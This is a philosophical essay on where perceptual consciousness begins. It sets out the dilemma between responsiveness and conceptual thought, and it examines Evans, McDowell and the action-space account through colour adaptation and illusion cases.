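# Practical Reasoning about Affordances and the Threshold for Perceptual Consciousness

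## Why is it hard to say where conscious perception begins?

A perceiver has perceptual consciousness when there is something it is like for them to perceive. When a person looks at a ripe tomato, she registers its colour and shape, and the tomato also looks some way to her. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this idea its standard wording in 1974. Ned Block calls it "phenomenal consciousness", which he explains simply as experience. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, prefers "felt experience" and sets aside whether the feeling is pleasant or painful.

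Many things respond to their surroundings, but it is far from obvious that all of them experience anything. Lakhany (2025) points out that unless every organism has experience or none does, we are left with a "messy middle ground" where some do and some don't. Organisms vary widely, from the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, to humans, with about 86 billion in the brain. Philosophers of perception have looked for what separates those that have experience from those that don't. One answer is that a perceiver is conscious when the actions its surroundings make possible are directly available to it as it works out what to do. Philosophers have turned to this unlikely answer because the more obvious ones have problems.

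More biology would help, though perhaps not enough. In *Zombies and Consciousness*, Kirk uses the prawn to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Much about how prawns work is still unknown. But even if zoologists learned all of it, including every neural mechanism and its role in the animal's life, they might still not know whether there is anything it is like to be a prawn. Kirk thinks that if built-in reflexes explained everything a prawn does, it would be at least doubtful that it has experiences. That judgment already relies on a view about what experience requires, which dissection cannot provide.

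### Responding, acting and thinking

Responsiveness is the capacity to behave differently depending on features of the environment, with or without experience. Both thermostats and dogs have it, so we can't use responsiveness alone to tell where conscious perception begins.

An affordance is an opportunity for action that something in the environment offers a particular agent. The psychologist J. J. Gibson, who coined the noun, introduced it in 1966 and discussed it most fully in a 1979 book. In *The Mental Affordance Hypothesis*, McClelland gives the example of a sturdy tree with plenty of branches, which affords climbing to a fit adult. Other trees afford climbing to a squirrel, so a tree's affordances depend on the climber as well as the tree. McClelland adds that the opportunity exists whether or not anyone notices it. A would-be climber can also mistake an unclimbable tree for a climbable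 one.

Talk of "perceiving affordances" often conflates several things that *Experience, Action and Affordance Perception* (Booth, 2006) distinguishes. A rock on a desert island affords grasping even if no human ever sees it. Someone's visual system may detect that the rock is graspable without the person being aware of this, which philosophers call subpersonal processing. Or the person may consciously see the rock as something to grasp. An experiment by Tucker and Ellis (1998), which McClelland describes, illustrates how automatic the processing can be. Participants pressed a button with one hand if a pictured object was upright and with the other if it was upside down. When the object was a teapot with its handle towards the right hand, they responded faster with the right hand and slower with the left. The task didn't involve gripping, but seeing the handle had apparently prepared them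 to grip. Although the participants saw the teapot, they hadn't decided to get ready to grasp it, so sensitivity to affordances alone looks like one more form of responsiveness.

Practical reasoning is deciding what to do based on one's goals and what one takes to be possible. For example, a girl reasons practically when she wants her ball back from the neighbour's garden, sees that the tree by the wall will bear her, and climbs it. Reacting to an affordance isn't enough. McClelland describes people with frontal lobe damage who cannot stop themselves from using whatever they see: they eat an apple whether or not they are hungry, and brush their teeth in the doctor's office. They eat the apple because it affords eating, and their goals play no part in it. Whether practical reasoning needs concepts is disputed, and the answer matters a good deal.

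Conceptual capacity is the capacity to think thoughts whose parts recombine freely with the parts of other thoughts. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this precise in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) with the generality constraint, under which anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, suppose a child can think that the kettle is hot and that the cup is empty. If she has the concepts involved, she can also think that the cup is hot and that the kettle is empty, even if neither thought has ever occurred to her. If she can't, her apparent thought about the kettle was closer to an undivided reaction to hot kettles.

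It is unsettled how strictly to read the constraint. *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues against Evans's strong version and for a weaker one, and the stricter the reading, the fewer creatures have concepts. Some philosophers also tie concepts to language. In *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Bermúdez and Macpherson (1998) argue that having a concept involves telling good inferences from bad ones, that doing this requires being able to justify at least some inferences, and that people give justifications in words. They conclude that no creature without language has concepts, which they call the Priority Principle. The second step is probably the weakest, since an animal might stop making an inference that keeps failing without being able to say what was wrong with it. They would answer that this is only sensitivity to which inferences work, and that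 having a concept requires more.

### Any experience, or this experience?

Two questions about consciousness are easy to confuse. Silverman (2017), in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*, uses Susan Hurley and Alva Noë's labels for them. The comparative question is why an experience has the character it has, such as why red looks the way it does and not the way green does. The absolute question is why there is any experience at all. The question of where conscious perception begins is the absolute one.

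A theory can do well on the comparative question without addressing the absolute one. The sensorimotor theory of perception, which Silverman defends, explains the character of experience by sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver or the object moves. The theory fits the softness of a sponge well, because to feel the softness is to find that the sponge yields when squeezed. But one of the theory's founders, Kevin O'Regan, concedes that someone can have complete practical mastery of these regularities without being conscious of anything in particular. His example is a driver deep in conversation who steers through traffic without being aware of it. To explain how a driver who does notice the road differs from her, O'Regan adds cognitive access, which means that what is perceived is available for thinking, planning, deciding or reporting.

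The driver also shows that the threshold can fall within one person as well as between species. On O'Regan's description, she has concepts, language and a driving licence, yet still fails to see the road consciously. So having some impressive capacity isn't enough for a creature to perceive consciously. What it perceives must also be connected to that capacity at the time.

Silverman further divides the absolute question into two. The first is which physical things are conscious, and why those things are. The second is how any physical thing could be conscious at all. Following David Chalmers, he calls these the easy problem and the hard problem, though the easy problem is also difficult. A list of brain states that accompany experience wouldn't solve it, because the list wouldn't explain why those states accompany experience when others don't. A threshold is primarily an answer to the easy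 problem, so it has to come with a reason why consciousness begins there.

### The dilemma

Four claims generate the difficulty. Each is attractive, and they cannot all be true.

1. Some things respond to their surroundings and experience nothing.
2. Human infants and many other animals perceive consciously.
3. Human infants and most other animals have no conceptual capacity.
4. What makes the difference between a conscious perceiver and everything else is either responsiveness or conceptual thought.

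If responsiveness is enough for consciousness, then anything that responds is conscious, which contradicts the first claim. Requiring conceptual thought instead would mean that infants and most animals are not conscious, which contradicts the second and third claims taken together.

The liberal horn of the dilemma is that if responding differently to different features of the environment is enough for conscious perception, very simple systems count as conscious perceivers. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms and breaks a circuit. A light-seeking toy has two light sensors wired to two motors so that it turns towards a lamp. The pupil of the eye narrows in bright light without the person feeling it. Anyone who thinks such responses are enough has to attribute a little experience to all three. Requiring more sensors or more kinds of response doesn't solve the problem,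 because a toy with a hundred light sensors seems no more likely to be conscious than a toy with two, and nobody has a principled way to choose a number.

Requiring conceptual thought for conscious perception would certainly exclude the toy. But it would also exclude infants and animals, such as a six-month-old following her mother's face across the room or a dog that has seen its lead come off the hook. This is the conservative horn of the dilemma, on which the requirement is too strong.

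The second claim is less secure than it seems. People credit babies and dogs with experience largely because of how they behave, but the toy shows that a simple mechanism can produce behaviour that looks like seeing. This puts the first two claims in slight tension, because the more one insists that responding isn't experiencing, the more one has to explain what in the dog goes beyond responding. The third claim depends on what a concept is, and would be safest on the Priority Principle. The fourth is the least plausible, since it amounts to saying that there is nothing worth considering between a thermostat and a thinker. Put that way it sounds silly, but two of the philosophers who thought hardest about perception and concepts wrote in ways that seem to leave very little room for anything in between.

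### Evans: experience as input to a reasoner

Evans is an instructive case because he began by granting animals states with content. His account starts with informational states, which carry information about an organism's surroundings, and his main example is hearing where a sound comes from. He thought direction comes to mean something for an animal when hearing connects with behaviour in a way that presumably benefits it, as when a rat swims to the place a sound came from, and not merely when its ears discriminate between sounds from different directions. The state then has nonconceptual content about space, which means the rat can be in it without having any concept of a direction.

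Evans held that evolution could have produced creatures with useful links of this sort long before it produced a conscious subject. For an experience to be conscious, the state must also feed "a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system", so that what the subject thinks, plans and decides varies systematically with the information in the state. Without this further link, the information belongs to some part of the brain rather than to the person.

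His example is blindsight. People with this condition report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them choose, they do much better than chance at saying what is there. They think they are guessing, and they tend not to act on the information unprompted.

Bermúdez and Macpherson accept the description but reject the conclusions Evans draws from it. Blindsight supports the claim that some perceptual sensitivity is not experience, and that this is why it never reaches the patient's reasoning. Evans makes the much stronger claim that, in a person with concepts, nothing counts as experience unless it can feed into reasoning. They think optical illusions are a problem for this claim, since an illusion can persist despite everything the viewer knows. Evans goes further still in claiming that a creature without concepts has no experience at all. He argues that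 our intuitive notion of a subject of experience requires it to have thoughts. They answer that common sense, if anything, treats feeling and thinking as separable. They add that if "thinking" means working out how to get what one wants given what one perceives, evidence from child psychology and animal behaviour indicates that creatures without language do it.

Bermúdez and Macpherson attribute Evans's position to a conflict in his philosophy. One strand, which he took from Kant by way of P. F. Strawson, sets reasoning persons apart from the rest of nature. The other explains even quite refined thoughts in terms of practical abilities, such as finding one's way about or keeping track of an object, which don't seem unique to persons. They call the combination unstable, which seems fair. A rat that navigates by sound has many of these practical abilities but none of the reasoning that the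 first strand reserves for persons.

Their criticism counts against the word "concept-applying" in Evans's condition. It counts less against the rest of the condition, that experience is perception available to planning and deliberation, and a middle way through the dilemma could start there. But their point about the direction of explanation makes this approach harder to defend. If blindsight patients can't reason with what they detect *because* they don't experience it, then availability to reasoning is a result of experience and cannot be what experience consists in. Blindsight alone doesn't settle the direction, because the experience and the availability are both missing, and either absence could explain the other.

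### McDowell: what animals lack

Evans held that concepts belong to the system that receives input from perception. John McDowell, who edited Evans's book for publication, disagreed, arguing in *Mind and World* (1994) that concepts are already involved in human perception itself.

McDowell's argument about knowledge starts from the idea that something outside our beliefs must constrain them, or thinking would only be a matter of keeping them consistent with one another. Experience is the natural candidate for that constraint. But a sensory impact without conceptual content could at most *cause* a belief, not be a reason for it. Following Wilfrid Sellars, McDowell calls the mistake of supposing otherwise the Myth of the Given. He concludes that experience must already have the sort of content one can judge to be true. When someone sees that a cat is on the mat, the capacities she would use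 to judge that it is there become active without her choosing to use them.

On McDowell's picture, animals share with us what he calls sensibility, a capacity to respond differentially to features of the environment, which working sense organs make possible. They lack experience in his special sense, since that draws on capacities only rational animals have. *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons* (Tumulty, 2008) collects his replies to critics on this point. He "would not dream of suggesting" that a dog sees patterns of colour and no objects. He holds that animals are perceptually sensitive to prey and predators, among other things, and allows them "responsiveness to objective reality". For McDowell, a dog that runs from danger is responding to a reason to run, but it can't step back from its inclination and ask whether the danger is reason enough.

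McDowell withholds the word "experience" from dogs because he uses it for the solution to a problem they don't have, which is how a mind that is made up freely can still be answerable to the world. Dogs don't make up their minds freely, so the problem doesn't arise for them. Sachs (2011), in *The Shape of a Good Question*, accordingly reads McDowell's line between rational and other animals as part of a description of what experience of an objective world requires. McDowell did not base the line on biological research into animals.

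McDowell has therefore neither shown nor said that there is nothing it is like to be a dog. That conclusion requires the further premise that only experience in his sense feels like anything, which his argument about justification doesn't provide. Several critics have nevertheless taken him to turn animals into mindless brutes. Crary (2012), in *Dogs and Concepts*, thinks they are wrong and notes that he explicitly rejects the picture of animals as automata. She also thinks it's hard to explain what is wrong with the criticism while keeping to his terminology. That seems right, because if a dog's sensibility is more than a thermostat's, we should be able to describe what more it involves, and we don't do that by saying it isn't conceptual capacity.

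The same gap exists for people. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, quotes McDowell's view that human beings start life as "mere animals" and that initiation into language is chiefly what turns them into thinkers and agents. On this view, what an infant has before learning language isn't experience in the technical sense. Tumulty raises the case of human beings who reach physical maturity without ever acquiring language. She argues that, on McDowell's account, even sharing in family and social life doesn't make them subjects of experience.

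### The ways out

One could accept the liberal horn and give up the first of the four claims. The resulting theory is very simple, but the word "conscious" no longer distinguishes seeing a lamp from being a toy that rolls towards one, which was the difference people wanted explained.

Accepting the conservative horn means giving up the second claim, and Richard Rorty came close to doing so. In a 1979 passage that Crary quotes, he invites readers to agree that knowledge, awareness, concepts and language, among other things, "descend on the shoulders of the bright child" at about the age of four, with no earlier form, however primitive. He compared animals to computers and record changers. He lists awareness alongside inference and justification, so he may not be denying that a three-year-old feels a grazed knee. But Donald Davidson attributes thoughts only to those who can interpret the speech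 of others. Anyone who combined this view with Evans's condition that experience requires thought would have to deny that a child who cannot yet interpret speech feels pain from a grazed knee.

Most people who take the dilemma seriously challenge the fourth claim and look for a middle requirement, something more than responding and less than thinking in concepts. Bermúdez and Macpherson propose that perceptual information becomes experience when its form lets it contribute to initiating and controlling action. Ward, Roberts and Clark (2011) develop this idea most fully in *Knowing What We Can Do*. On their "action-space" account, to perceive consciously is to grasp, without needing concepts, what one's present surroundings put one in a position to do. Crary instead revises the third claim, seeking a notion of concept flexible enough to apply to the lives of dogs. In practice this is also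 a middle requirement, because she still has to say what flexible concepts are and why a toy has none.

Others think it is a mistake to look for a threshold at all. Godfrey-Smith is a gradualist about the evolution of experience, and if experience comes in degrees, there may be no answer to whether a prawn is above or below the threshold. The dilemma remains, though, because a gradualist still has to say what a dog has more of than a prawn, and responsiveness and conceptual thought are no better as scales than as thresholds.

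Others deny that a capacity for thinking or acting could ever show where conscious perception begins. Chalmers argues that a being could have every such capacity and no experience. Block argues that a subject can have experiences to which it has no cognitive access. Evan Thompson holds that consciousness depends on being alive, and in particular on how an organism maintains itself, so a machine's abilities would not show that it was conscious unless it also maintained itself as an organism does.

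### What a middle requirement has to do

The requirement must exclude thermostats, light-seeking toys and reflexes while admitting at least some creatures without concepts, and it must do both by the same principle. A list of approved animals would classify them correctly but explain nothing. Words such as "planning" and "reasoning" are risky here because a loose reading covers a chess program, which can even report its moves, while a strict reading brings back the generality constraint. The requirement has to specify a kind of reasoning that a chimpanzee or a one-year-old can do and a thermostat can't, without relying on the fact that the chimpanzee is conscious.

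Any requirement for conscious perception also has to distinguish conscious from unconscious perception within one person. Blindsight patients and absent-minded drivers have all the concepts that could be needed, so the requirement must concern how a particular perception connects with the rest of what the person can do.

If grasping one's opportunities for action means *experiencing* them, then the theory is circular, since it explains experience by experience. Ward, Roberts and Clark see this and stipulate that the grasp is "non-phenomenal". They are right to do so, but it makes their task harder, because they must now explain why a grasp that isn't defined as felt should feel like anything. They must also answer the worry about blindsight, and give some reason to think that availability to reasoning makes a state conscious, when consciousness could equally be what makes the state available.

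Finally, a requirement that mentions affordances must not imply that people can't see unfamiliar objects. John Campbell raised this objection to Gibson. Suppose someone sees a strange piece of apparatus that might be a television or a paperweight, or might electrocute whoever touches it. She has no idea what it affords, so if she saw only affordances, she shouldn't be able to see it until someone told her what it was for. Booth replies that Gibson's followers needn't hold that people see only affordances, and that Campbell has picked the wrong kind of affordance. In her example, a grenade lands next to Ben, who doesn't know what it is. He can still see that he could throw or kick it, and if his friend shouts at him to throw it back through the window, nobody would expect him to refuse on the grounds that he doesn't know what it's for. Perceiving opportunities this basic doesn't require knowing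 what kind of artefact a thing is, and it couldn't if infants and animals are to perceive them.

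## How could grasping one's possible actions make perception conscious?

Ben doesn't know that the thing at his feet is a grenade, but he can see that he could throw it or kick it. Ward, Roberts and Clark think that conscious seeing consists in grasping opportunities like these. In *Knowing What We Can Do*, they write that being directly aware of the actions open to one, in a sense of "aware" that doesn't presuppose feeling, "just is" having perceptual experience. This action-space account goes beyond the idea, which most people would accept, that seeing a thing usually tells you what you could do with it. It denies that we first have a visual experience and then work out from it what we can do.

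They introduce the idea with a thought experiment. A creature supposedly sees the world upside down, but its movements always succeed, and it is used to this. It can plan a hard climb and then carry out the plan. They expect readers to find that they can't really imagine the world looking upside down to this creature. But a reader who already thinks that how things look is separate from what one can do will probably find it easy to imagine. The example also concerns orientation in space, where looks and abilities are hardest to separate. It is difficult to say what it could mean for a cup to look to be on someone's left if she had no readiness at all to reach or turn left for it. Colour, the subject of much of the argument, is a harder case for the account.

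### Two directions of dependence

Philosophers who connect perception with action disagree about which explains the other. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) models all perception on touch, as when a blind person perceives a cluttered room by moving around it and probing. He thinks that to perceive is to understand, without having to put it into words, how movement affects sensory stimulation. For example, a line looks vertical to a viewer because she implicitly knows that her sensations will stay much the same if she nods her head along it and will change in a regular way if she moves her head from side to side. A tomato looks like a sphere rather than the front half of one because she knows how her sensations would change if she walked around it.

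Pettit (2003) argues in *Looks as Powers* that an object looks red to someone when it "manifestly enables" her to sift it from objects of other colours, sort it with objects of the same colour, and track it as its surroundings change. Pettit thinks there is no red look over and above being enabled in these ways, whereas the traditional view is that people can do these things because red things share a look. Ward, Roberts and Clark agree with him and extend his proposal from colour to visual experience in general. They explain experience by our knowledge of how what we sense affects what we can do, whereas Noë explains it by our knowledge of how our actions would affect what we sense.

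A ball flying at someone's head shows the difference. Pettit ties the ball's looking fast to its prompting her to judge that it is fast and to duck. Hurley and Noë thought their own theory could explain this: the ball looks avoidable by ducking because it looks as though ducking would change how the scene looks. Roberts (2007) defends the action-space account at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *Action and Experience*. Against Hurley and Noë, he argues that she ducks so that the ball won't hurt her, and that how it looks from down there hardly matters to her. His better argument is that putting red things in a pile doesn't change how they look. The abilities Pettit uses to explain colour therefore have no relevant sensory consequences to anticipate.

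Pettit needs many abilities to explain how each colour looks. A red pen and a green pen both stand out on a white desk, so looking red can't just be a matter of standing out on the desk. He therefore includes what the perceiver expects to be able to do in other conditions, such as finding the red pen easily on a lawn but with difficulty on a red carpet. This threatens to make the explanation circular. If looking red is partly a matter of seeming easy to tell from things that look green, and looking green is explained the same way, the account seems to explain how some things look by how other things look. Roberts accepts the circularity but denies that it is vicious, because he thinks nobody could perceive one colour without some grasp of how the colours resemble and differ.

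Even so, a network of similarities might fit the colours in more than one way. Perhaps two people could agree on every comparison while red looked to one as green looks to the other. Ward's *The 'Agent' in Magenta* replies that human colour space is too asymmetrical for this. Red can be the most saturated of the pure hues, and yellow at its most saturated still looks closest to a colourless patch of equal brightness. Any swap would disturb such relations. That seems a good answer for people, but it wouldn't help with a creature whose colours were arranged symmetrically, and it would be strange if the abilities fixed how colours look for us but not for that creature.

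### What an action space contains

An action space is the range of goals and projects that someone's present perceptual contact with the world puts within her reach. In Ward, Roberts and Clark's example, someone with a beer glass in front of her might try simply to lift it, to stop it at a particular height, or to show off by holding it in an elaborate way. She could do each of these with many slightly different movements, and she needn't know how they differ. Her attention and her plans limit which possibilities she grasps. She can also be wrong about what she can do, since people routinely overestimate how far they can reach from a fixed position. Ward, Roberts and Clark therefore admit that "knowing what we can do" is a slight overstatement, because nobody can know something false. Their account depends instead on what she implicitly takes herself to be ready to do, which they call her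 poise over the action space.

Some of these actions are mental. Following Mohan Matthen, they count recognising a thing again, grouping it with others, comparing it and keeping track of it as "epistemic actions". Without epistemic actions the account could say little about colour, because a red cup and a blue cup of the same shape allow nearly the same bodily actions. One might object that the visual system does this sorting automatically, so it isn't anybody's action. They agree that early visual processing is not something a person does, but they count only the abilities it gives her, which she uses when, for example, she picks the ripe tomatoes out of a box. Ward suggests a reason for calling these actions, which is that perhaps it makes sense to credit someone with such an ability only if she could use it to sort and group real objects.

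Her grasp of the possibilities also has to be direct. A sighted person looking at a letter slot knows straight away that she could put a finger on each side of it, whereas DF, a patient who can post cards through a slot whose angle she cannot see, would have to try it to find out. Pettit at one point explains directness by saying that one *sees* the object as enabling one to act. Roberts points out that if seeing one's opportunities is itself a perceptual experience, the account is circular, because it explains perceptual experience in terms of perceptual experience. He proposes instead that someone has direct access to a possible action when the possibility, whenever it is present, can influence what she decides to do without her having to infer that it is there. She doesn't have to inspect her options inwardly. This avoids the circularity, but it makes the account depend on what counts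 as deciding.

Ward, Roberts and Clark connect experience with planning, which they distinguish from being about to move. A first-order disposition to act is a readiness to carry out a particular routine, such as closing one's hand around a cup. Planning involves a "second order disposition", which is a readiness to come up with such a routine. Suppose someone sees a cup of tea on the far side of a table but isn't about to reach for it. If she wanted tea, she could come up with a way to get it, such as reaching around the milk jug, walking round the table, or asking somebody to pass the cup. On the action-space account, she sees the cup consciously because what she detects informs this capacity, whether or not she ever wants tea.

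### More than skill and less than conceptual thought

Practical skill isn't enough for poise. Ward, Roberts and Clark mention the unreflective know-how of using a tennis racquet, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished from knowing facts. A player might return a serve well without being able to use the visual information for anything else. To be poised over an action space, she must be able to use her skills in ways that suit both the scene and her current aims, for instance by letting the ball go because it is heading out.

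Roberts imagines a primitive creature that swims towards a certain stimulus whenever it appears. If the stimulus is a sign of food, this may be what the creature ought to do. But it has no alternatives to choose between, and Roberts notes that an amateur could build a robot that did the same. He then imagines a creature that can either swim or stay where it is, and that swims when it is hungry. He thinks that if this creature can fit the choice into its plans and goals, there is a way the stimulus looks to it. He admits that people's intuitions are less clear about this case.

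Suppose the light-seeking toy had a battery gauge and headed for the lamp only when its charge was low. It would then do different things in the same scene depending on its internal state, but it seems no more likely to experience the lamp than it was before. If this were enough for choosing, the account would again count too many systems as conscious. On Roberts's fuller description, the agent must be able to fit a number of possible actions into activity that she directs at her goals over time, so that she can treat one scene differently when she wants different things. The toy has only one goal and one way of pursuing it. This difference is real, but it looks like one of degree, since a designer could add goals and options to the toy one at a time.

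But the account doesn't require concepts. Ward, Roberts and Clark describe a perceiver that grasps that a piece of fruit affords eating, but can't grasp whether other things it perceives afford eating or whether the fruit would serve its other goals. This perceiver fails the generality constraint because it can't freely recombine the parts of what it grasps, yet it can still include the fruit in its plans for what to do next. Roberts adds that this sort of grasp might count as conceptual on a less demanding definition of "concept", which he regards as a matter of terminology. He is right that the label doesn't matter much, but someone still has to show that an animal whose grasp is so tied to one context is planning and hasn't merely acquired a complicated habit.

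### Kohler's two-coloured goggles

The main experimental argument for preferring Pettit's direction to Noë's comes from work that the psychologist Ivo Kohler published in English in 1964. As Ward, Roberts and Clark describe it, people wore goggles with the left half of each lens tinted blue and the right half yellow. At first, a white wall looked half blue and half yellow to someone facing it, and all blue or all yellow to someone looking through one side of the goggles. After several weeks, colours looked normal again and the wearers classified them normally too. The three philosophers don't report the number of participants or any measurements, so their argument rests only on the pattern of disturbance and recovery.

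Hurley and Noë's sensorimotor explanation was that the expectations belonging to each colour depend on an underlying pattern in how sensation varies with movement. In their view, the goggles leave this pattern alone and only give it "new clothing", which the wearer has to learn to see through. Ward, Roberts and Clark ask which pattern this could be. The table shows what happens at each stage when someone looks from one side of a white wall to the other.

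| | Before the goggles | Goggles just on | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the eye | Same colour throughout | Changes between blue and yellow | Still changes between blue and yellow |
| How the wall looks | White throughout | Blue on one side, yellow on the other | White throughout |
| How the wearer is disposed to sort its parts | Together | Apart | Together |
| Which sorting fits the wall's real colour | Together | Together | Together |

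If "sensation" means stimulation of the eye, then the way it depends on movement changes when the goggles go on and never changes back, so it can't explain why the wall ends up looking as it did at the start. If "sensation" means how things look, then the way it depends on movement changes and later recovers, so it isn't constant either. The sensorimotor theorist must look for a more abstract pattern that the stages share, and Ward, Roberts and Clark can't see how to describe one in sensorimotor terms. Their own constant, in the bottom row, is that the parts of the wall belong together in colour, whatever anyone is wearing. The goggles make the wearer misjudge how they belong together, and she adapts by bringing her dispositions back into line with it.

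The wearer's dispositions follow her experience exactly, as the account predicts, but every theory on which people sort things by how they look predicts the same. The table would be no different if the wall first came to look white again and she put its two halves together for that reason. The goggles could therefore count against Noë without supporting the idea that looks consist in dispositions. To support that idea, we would need a case in which looks and dispositions differed, or some independent reason to think that one produces the other.

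It isn't clear that the goggles count against Noë, either. His theory concerns what the perceiver *knows* about how stimulation depends on movement, and this knowledge can change while the goggles stay on. Noë emphasises Kohler's other experiments, in which people wore prisms that shifted or reversed what they saw. One wearer reported slanting walls and roads that arched like waves. With left-right reversal, objects on the left later came to look as though they were on the right. If the wearers explored their surroundings actively, these objects eventually looked as though they were on the left again, though they still stimulated the parts of the retina and brain that objects on the right normally stimulate. As with the goggles, experience recovered while the stimulation stayed altered. Noë counts this in his favour, since people recovered by learning how stimulation now depended on movement.

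He does need to explain why learning a *new* pattern should bring back the *old* experience. For the prisms, a natural answer is that the wearer still has to reach left to pick up what is on her left. But that is very close to the action-space explanation, which says that what she can do stays the same. With colour, nothing so obvious connects the new pattern with the old look, so it is fair to ask him what stays constant.

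*The 'Agent' in Magenta* offers a candidate for what the adapted wearer of Kohler's goggles detects. The philosopher Justin Broackes holds that a colour is a way in which a surface changes the light that falls on it into the light it reflects. David Philipona and Kevin O'Regan calculated this change for 1,600 standard colour chips. Some surfaces change light more simply than others, and from these differences they could predict, to within a single chip, which shades people would judge to be pure hues. Since the goggles tint the light only after it has left the wall, they don't affect how the wall changes it. A sensorimotor theorist can therefore say that the adapted wearer has learned to detect, through the goggles, the same way of changing light that she detected before.

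Ward accepts the constant but denies that it makes the theory of colour perception sensorimotor. People also discover a table's shape by walking round it, and nobody concludes that being square consists in how the table looks from various places. He thinks that knowing how appearances change enables us to perceive colours, but that perceiving them consists in grasping how we could sort, recognise and track things. This doesn't settle much, because Noë can draw the same distinction and say that sorting is something enabled, not part of what perceiving consists in.

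Ward has better evidence from synaesthetes who see printed letters as coloured. They don't expect these colours to change with lighting and movement as the colour of a surface would, so Noë's explanation can't account for why a letter's red looks like ordinary red. But the two reds have similar effects on what the person can do. When experimenters hid a triangle of b's among d's, it quickly stood out for the synaesthetes, as it would for anyone if the letters were in different inks. Synaesthetes are also slower to identify a black letter on a background that matches the colour they see it as having. These findings favour Pettit over Noë. But Ward says that the triangle stands out *because* the synaesthetes see the letters as different colours, which makes the ability a result of how the letters look rather than the reverse.

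The dispute is narrower than it seems, because Roberts allows that the brain may use sensorimotor regularities to guide actions like catching a ball, and that these regularities have a place in experience. Someone standing in front of a solid cube as tall as she is may grasp what she could do if she were behind it or on top of it, and this may affect how it looks to her now. But Roberts rejects the claim that what she grasps is the sensory changes.

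### Seeing what isn't there

In the Hermann grid, faint grey dots appear where white lines cross on a black background. Someone who knows the illusion still sees the dots, even though she knows there aren't any and so doesn't think she can do anything with them. Ward, Roberts and Clark reply that experience represents possibilities for action and that these representations can be false. She implicitly takes herself to be able to locate the dots and to tell their shade from the white lines and the black squares, while explicitly judging that there is nothing there. The two can conflict because the implicit grasp doesn't involve judging or applying concepts. A hallucination also misrepresents possibilities for action, but to a greater degree. On Roberts's description, to hallucinate a red patch on one's right is to be ready to reach right to touch it, to move left to avoid it, and to group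 it with pinkish things sooner than with greenish ones.

Roberts argues that illusions can still be mistakes about the world on this view, even though it explains perception in terms of one's own possible actions. He adapts an example from the philosopher Rick Grush. Part of hearing a siren as pulsating is being ready to tap a finger or wave a hand in time with it. Suppose an echo makes the pulse seem faster than it is. The listener wrongly thinks that tapping at the faster rate will keep time with the siren, but she is right that she can tap that fast. Perception therefore presents actions as *appropriate* to things, and it can be wrong about those things.

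The repair raises a problem. Tapping at a certain rate is appropriate only if the siren pulses at that rate, so the listener may seem to need to hear the rate before she can find her tapping to match. Roberts resists this, arguing that an animal that had to form a neutral description of its surroundings and then infer what to do would be slower than one that perceived the possibilities straight away. This is a reasonable argument about efficiency, but it doesn't show that our experience has no neutral content, since evolution could have given us both kinds of content.

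The Müller-Lyer illusion is a harder case. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but someone who knows this isn't tempted to point to either when asked which is longer, so it is unclear in what sense she is poised to treat them differently. Roberts considers saying that the information only has to be *apt* for use in her planning, whether or not it is ever used. He worries that this is obscure, and that a person whose planning it never affected would be no better off than a blindsight patient. The alternative is that she is disposed to treat the lines as unequal, but her judgement overrides the disposition. He cites some evidence that illusions affect the choice of action. In the similar Ponzo illusion, people use a different type of grip for the line that looks longer, while in the Müller-Lyer illusion the gap between finger and thumb matches the true length.

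Ordinary colours present a related problem. Ward describes his cream office wall, part of which is in deep shadow. Judging each patch alone, he might sort the shadowed one with black objects and the bright one with white objects, yet the wall looks cream all over. If looks are sorting abilities, it ought to look patchy. Ward replies that we grasp two sets of abilities at once: how to sort the patches by their appearance in this light, and how to sort them by the wall's lasting colour. This fits the fact that people can notice the shadow and the uniform colour together. But if "sorting by appearance" means sorting by how things look, the account is circular. To avoid this, Ward would have to define those abilities in terms of which samples a person can and cannot tell apart, as he does when he introduces them. He would still have to explain why the wall's uniform colour is normally so much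 more noticeable than its patches.

### Idle looking and distant stars

A passenger gazing out of a train at the passing fields isn't planning anything, but she still consciously sees them. Ward, Roberts and Clark reply that what she sees still leaves her ready to respond to things according to how they might help or hinder goals she could have, and that this readiness is enough for consciousness even if she doesn't use it.

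This relies on the idea, which Roberts found obscure, that information can be apt for planning without affecting it. Suppose the passenger remembered that a friend lived along the line. She would start looking for the house and would use what she saw without being prompted, whereas a blindsight patient would need a prompt. So the two differ even while the passenger does nothing. Her experience is happening now, but her readiness to use what she sees is a fact about what she would do if her goals changed. This may still seem odd, and anyone who can't accept it will say that the readiness is only a sign of the experience.

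If possible actions make up experience, losing the ability to act should change how things look. Roberts accepts that what an agent's body can do affects what she experiences. Suppose someone breaks her leg and can no longer climb a flight of stairs. The stairs may look more daunting, but it's hard to believe that they stop looking like the stairs she saw yesterday. A defender of the account can reply that most of the action space survives, because she can still count the steps, compare them with other stairs, or throw a ball up them. That is plausible, though several of these actions are epistemic, and climbing, which is what stairs are for, seems to contribute surprisingly little to how they look.

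Stars are the extreme case, since nobody can reach or move one. The account can again appeal to epistemic actions. A person looking at Sirius can pick it out, compare it with its neighbours, follow it across the sky and find it again the next night, and a sailor can steer by it. Roberts treats telling objects apart at a distance as characteristic of vision, so he has no reason to exclude stars. But someone who knows nothing about the sky and isn't going anywhere can do little more than tell this point of light from the dark and from other points, and think about it if she wants to. Here the action-space account relies on practical reasoning without bodily action, which makes it hard to distinguish from the view that conscious perception is cognitive access.

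In a two-part paper, Clark and Naomi Eilan both criticise strong sensorimotor theories. Clark thinks they fail to account for how insensitive much of the mind's processing is to the details of movement. Eilan argues that attention explains the sense in which seeing is active, and that links with action can't fully explain what an experience is like. Stargazing seems to fit her view, because the stargazer has to attend to a star before she can compare it with anything. Ward, Roberts and Clark could count attending as another epistemic action. But if noticing something counts as acting on it, it is unsurprising that every experience involves a possible action, and they would have to show that their claim isn't true merely by definition.

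## Can a creature reason about what to do without having concepts?

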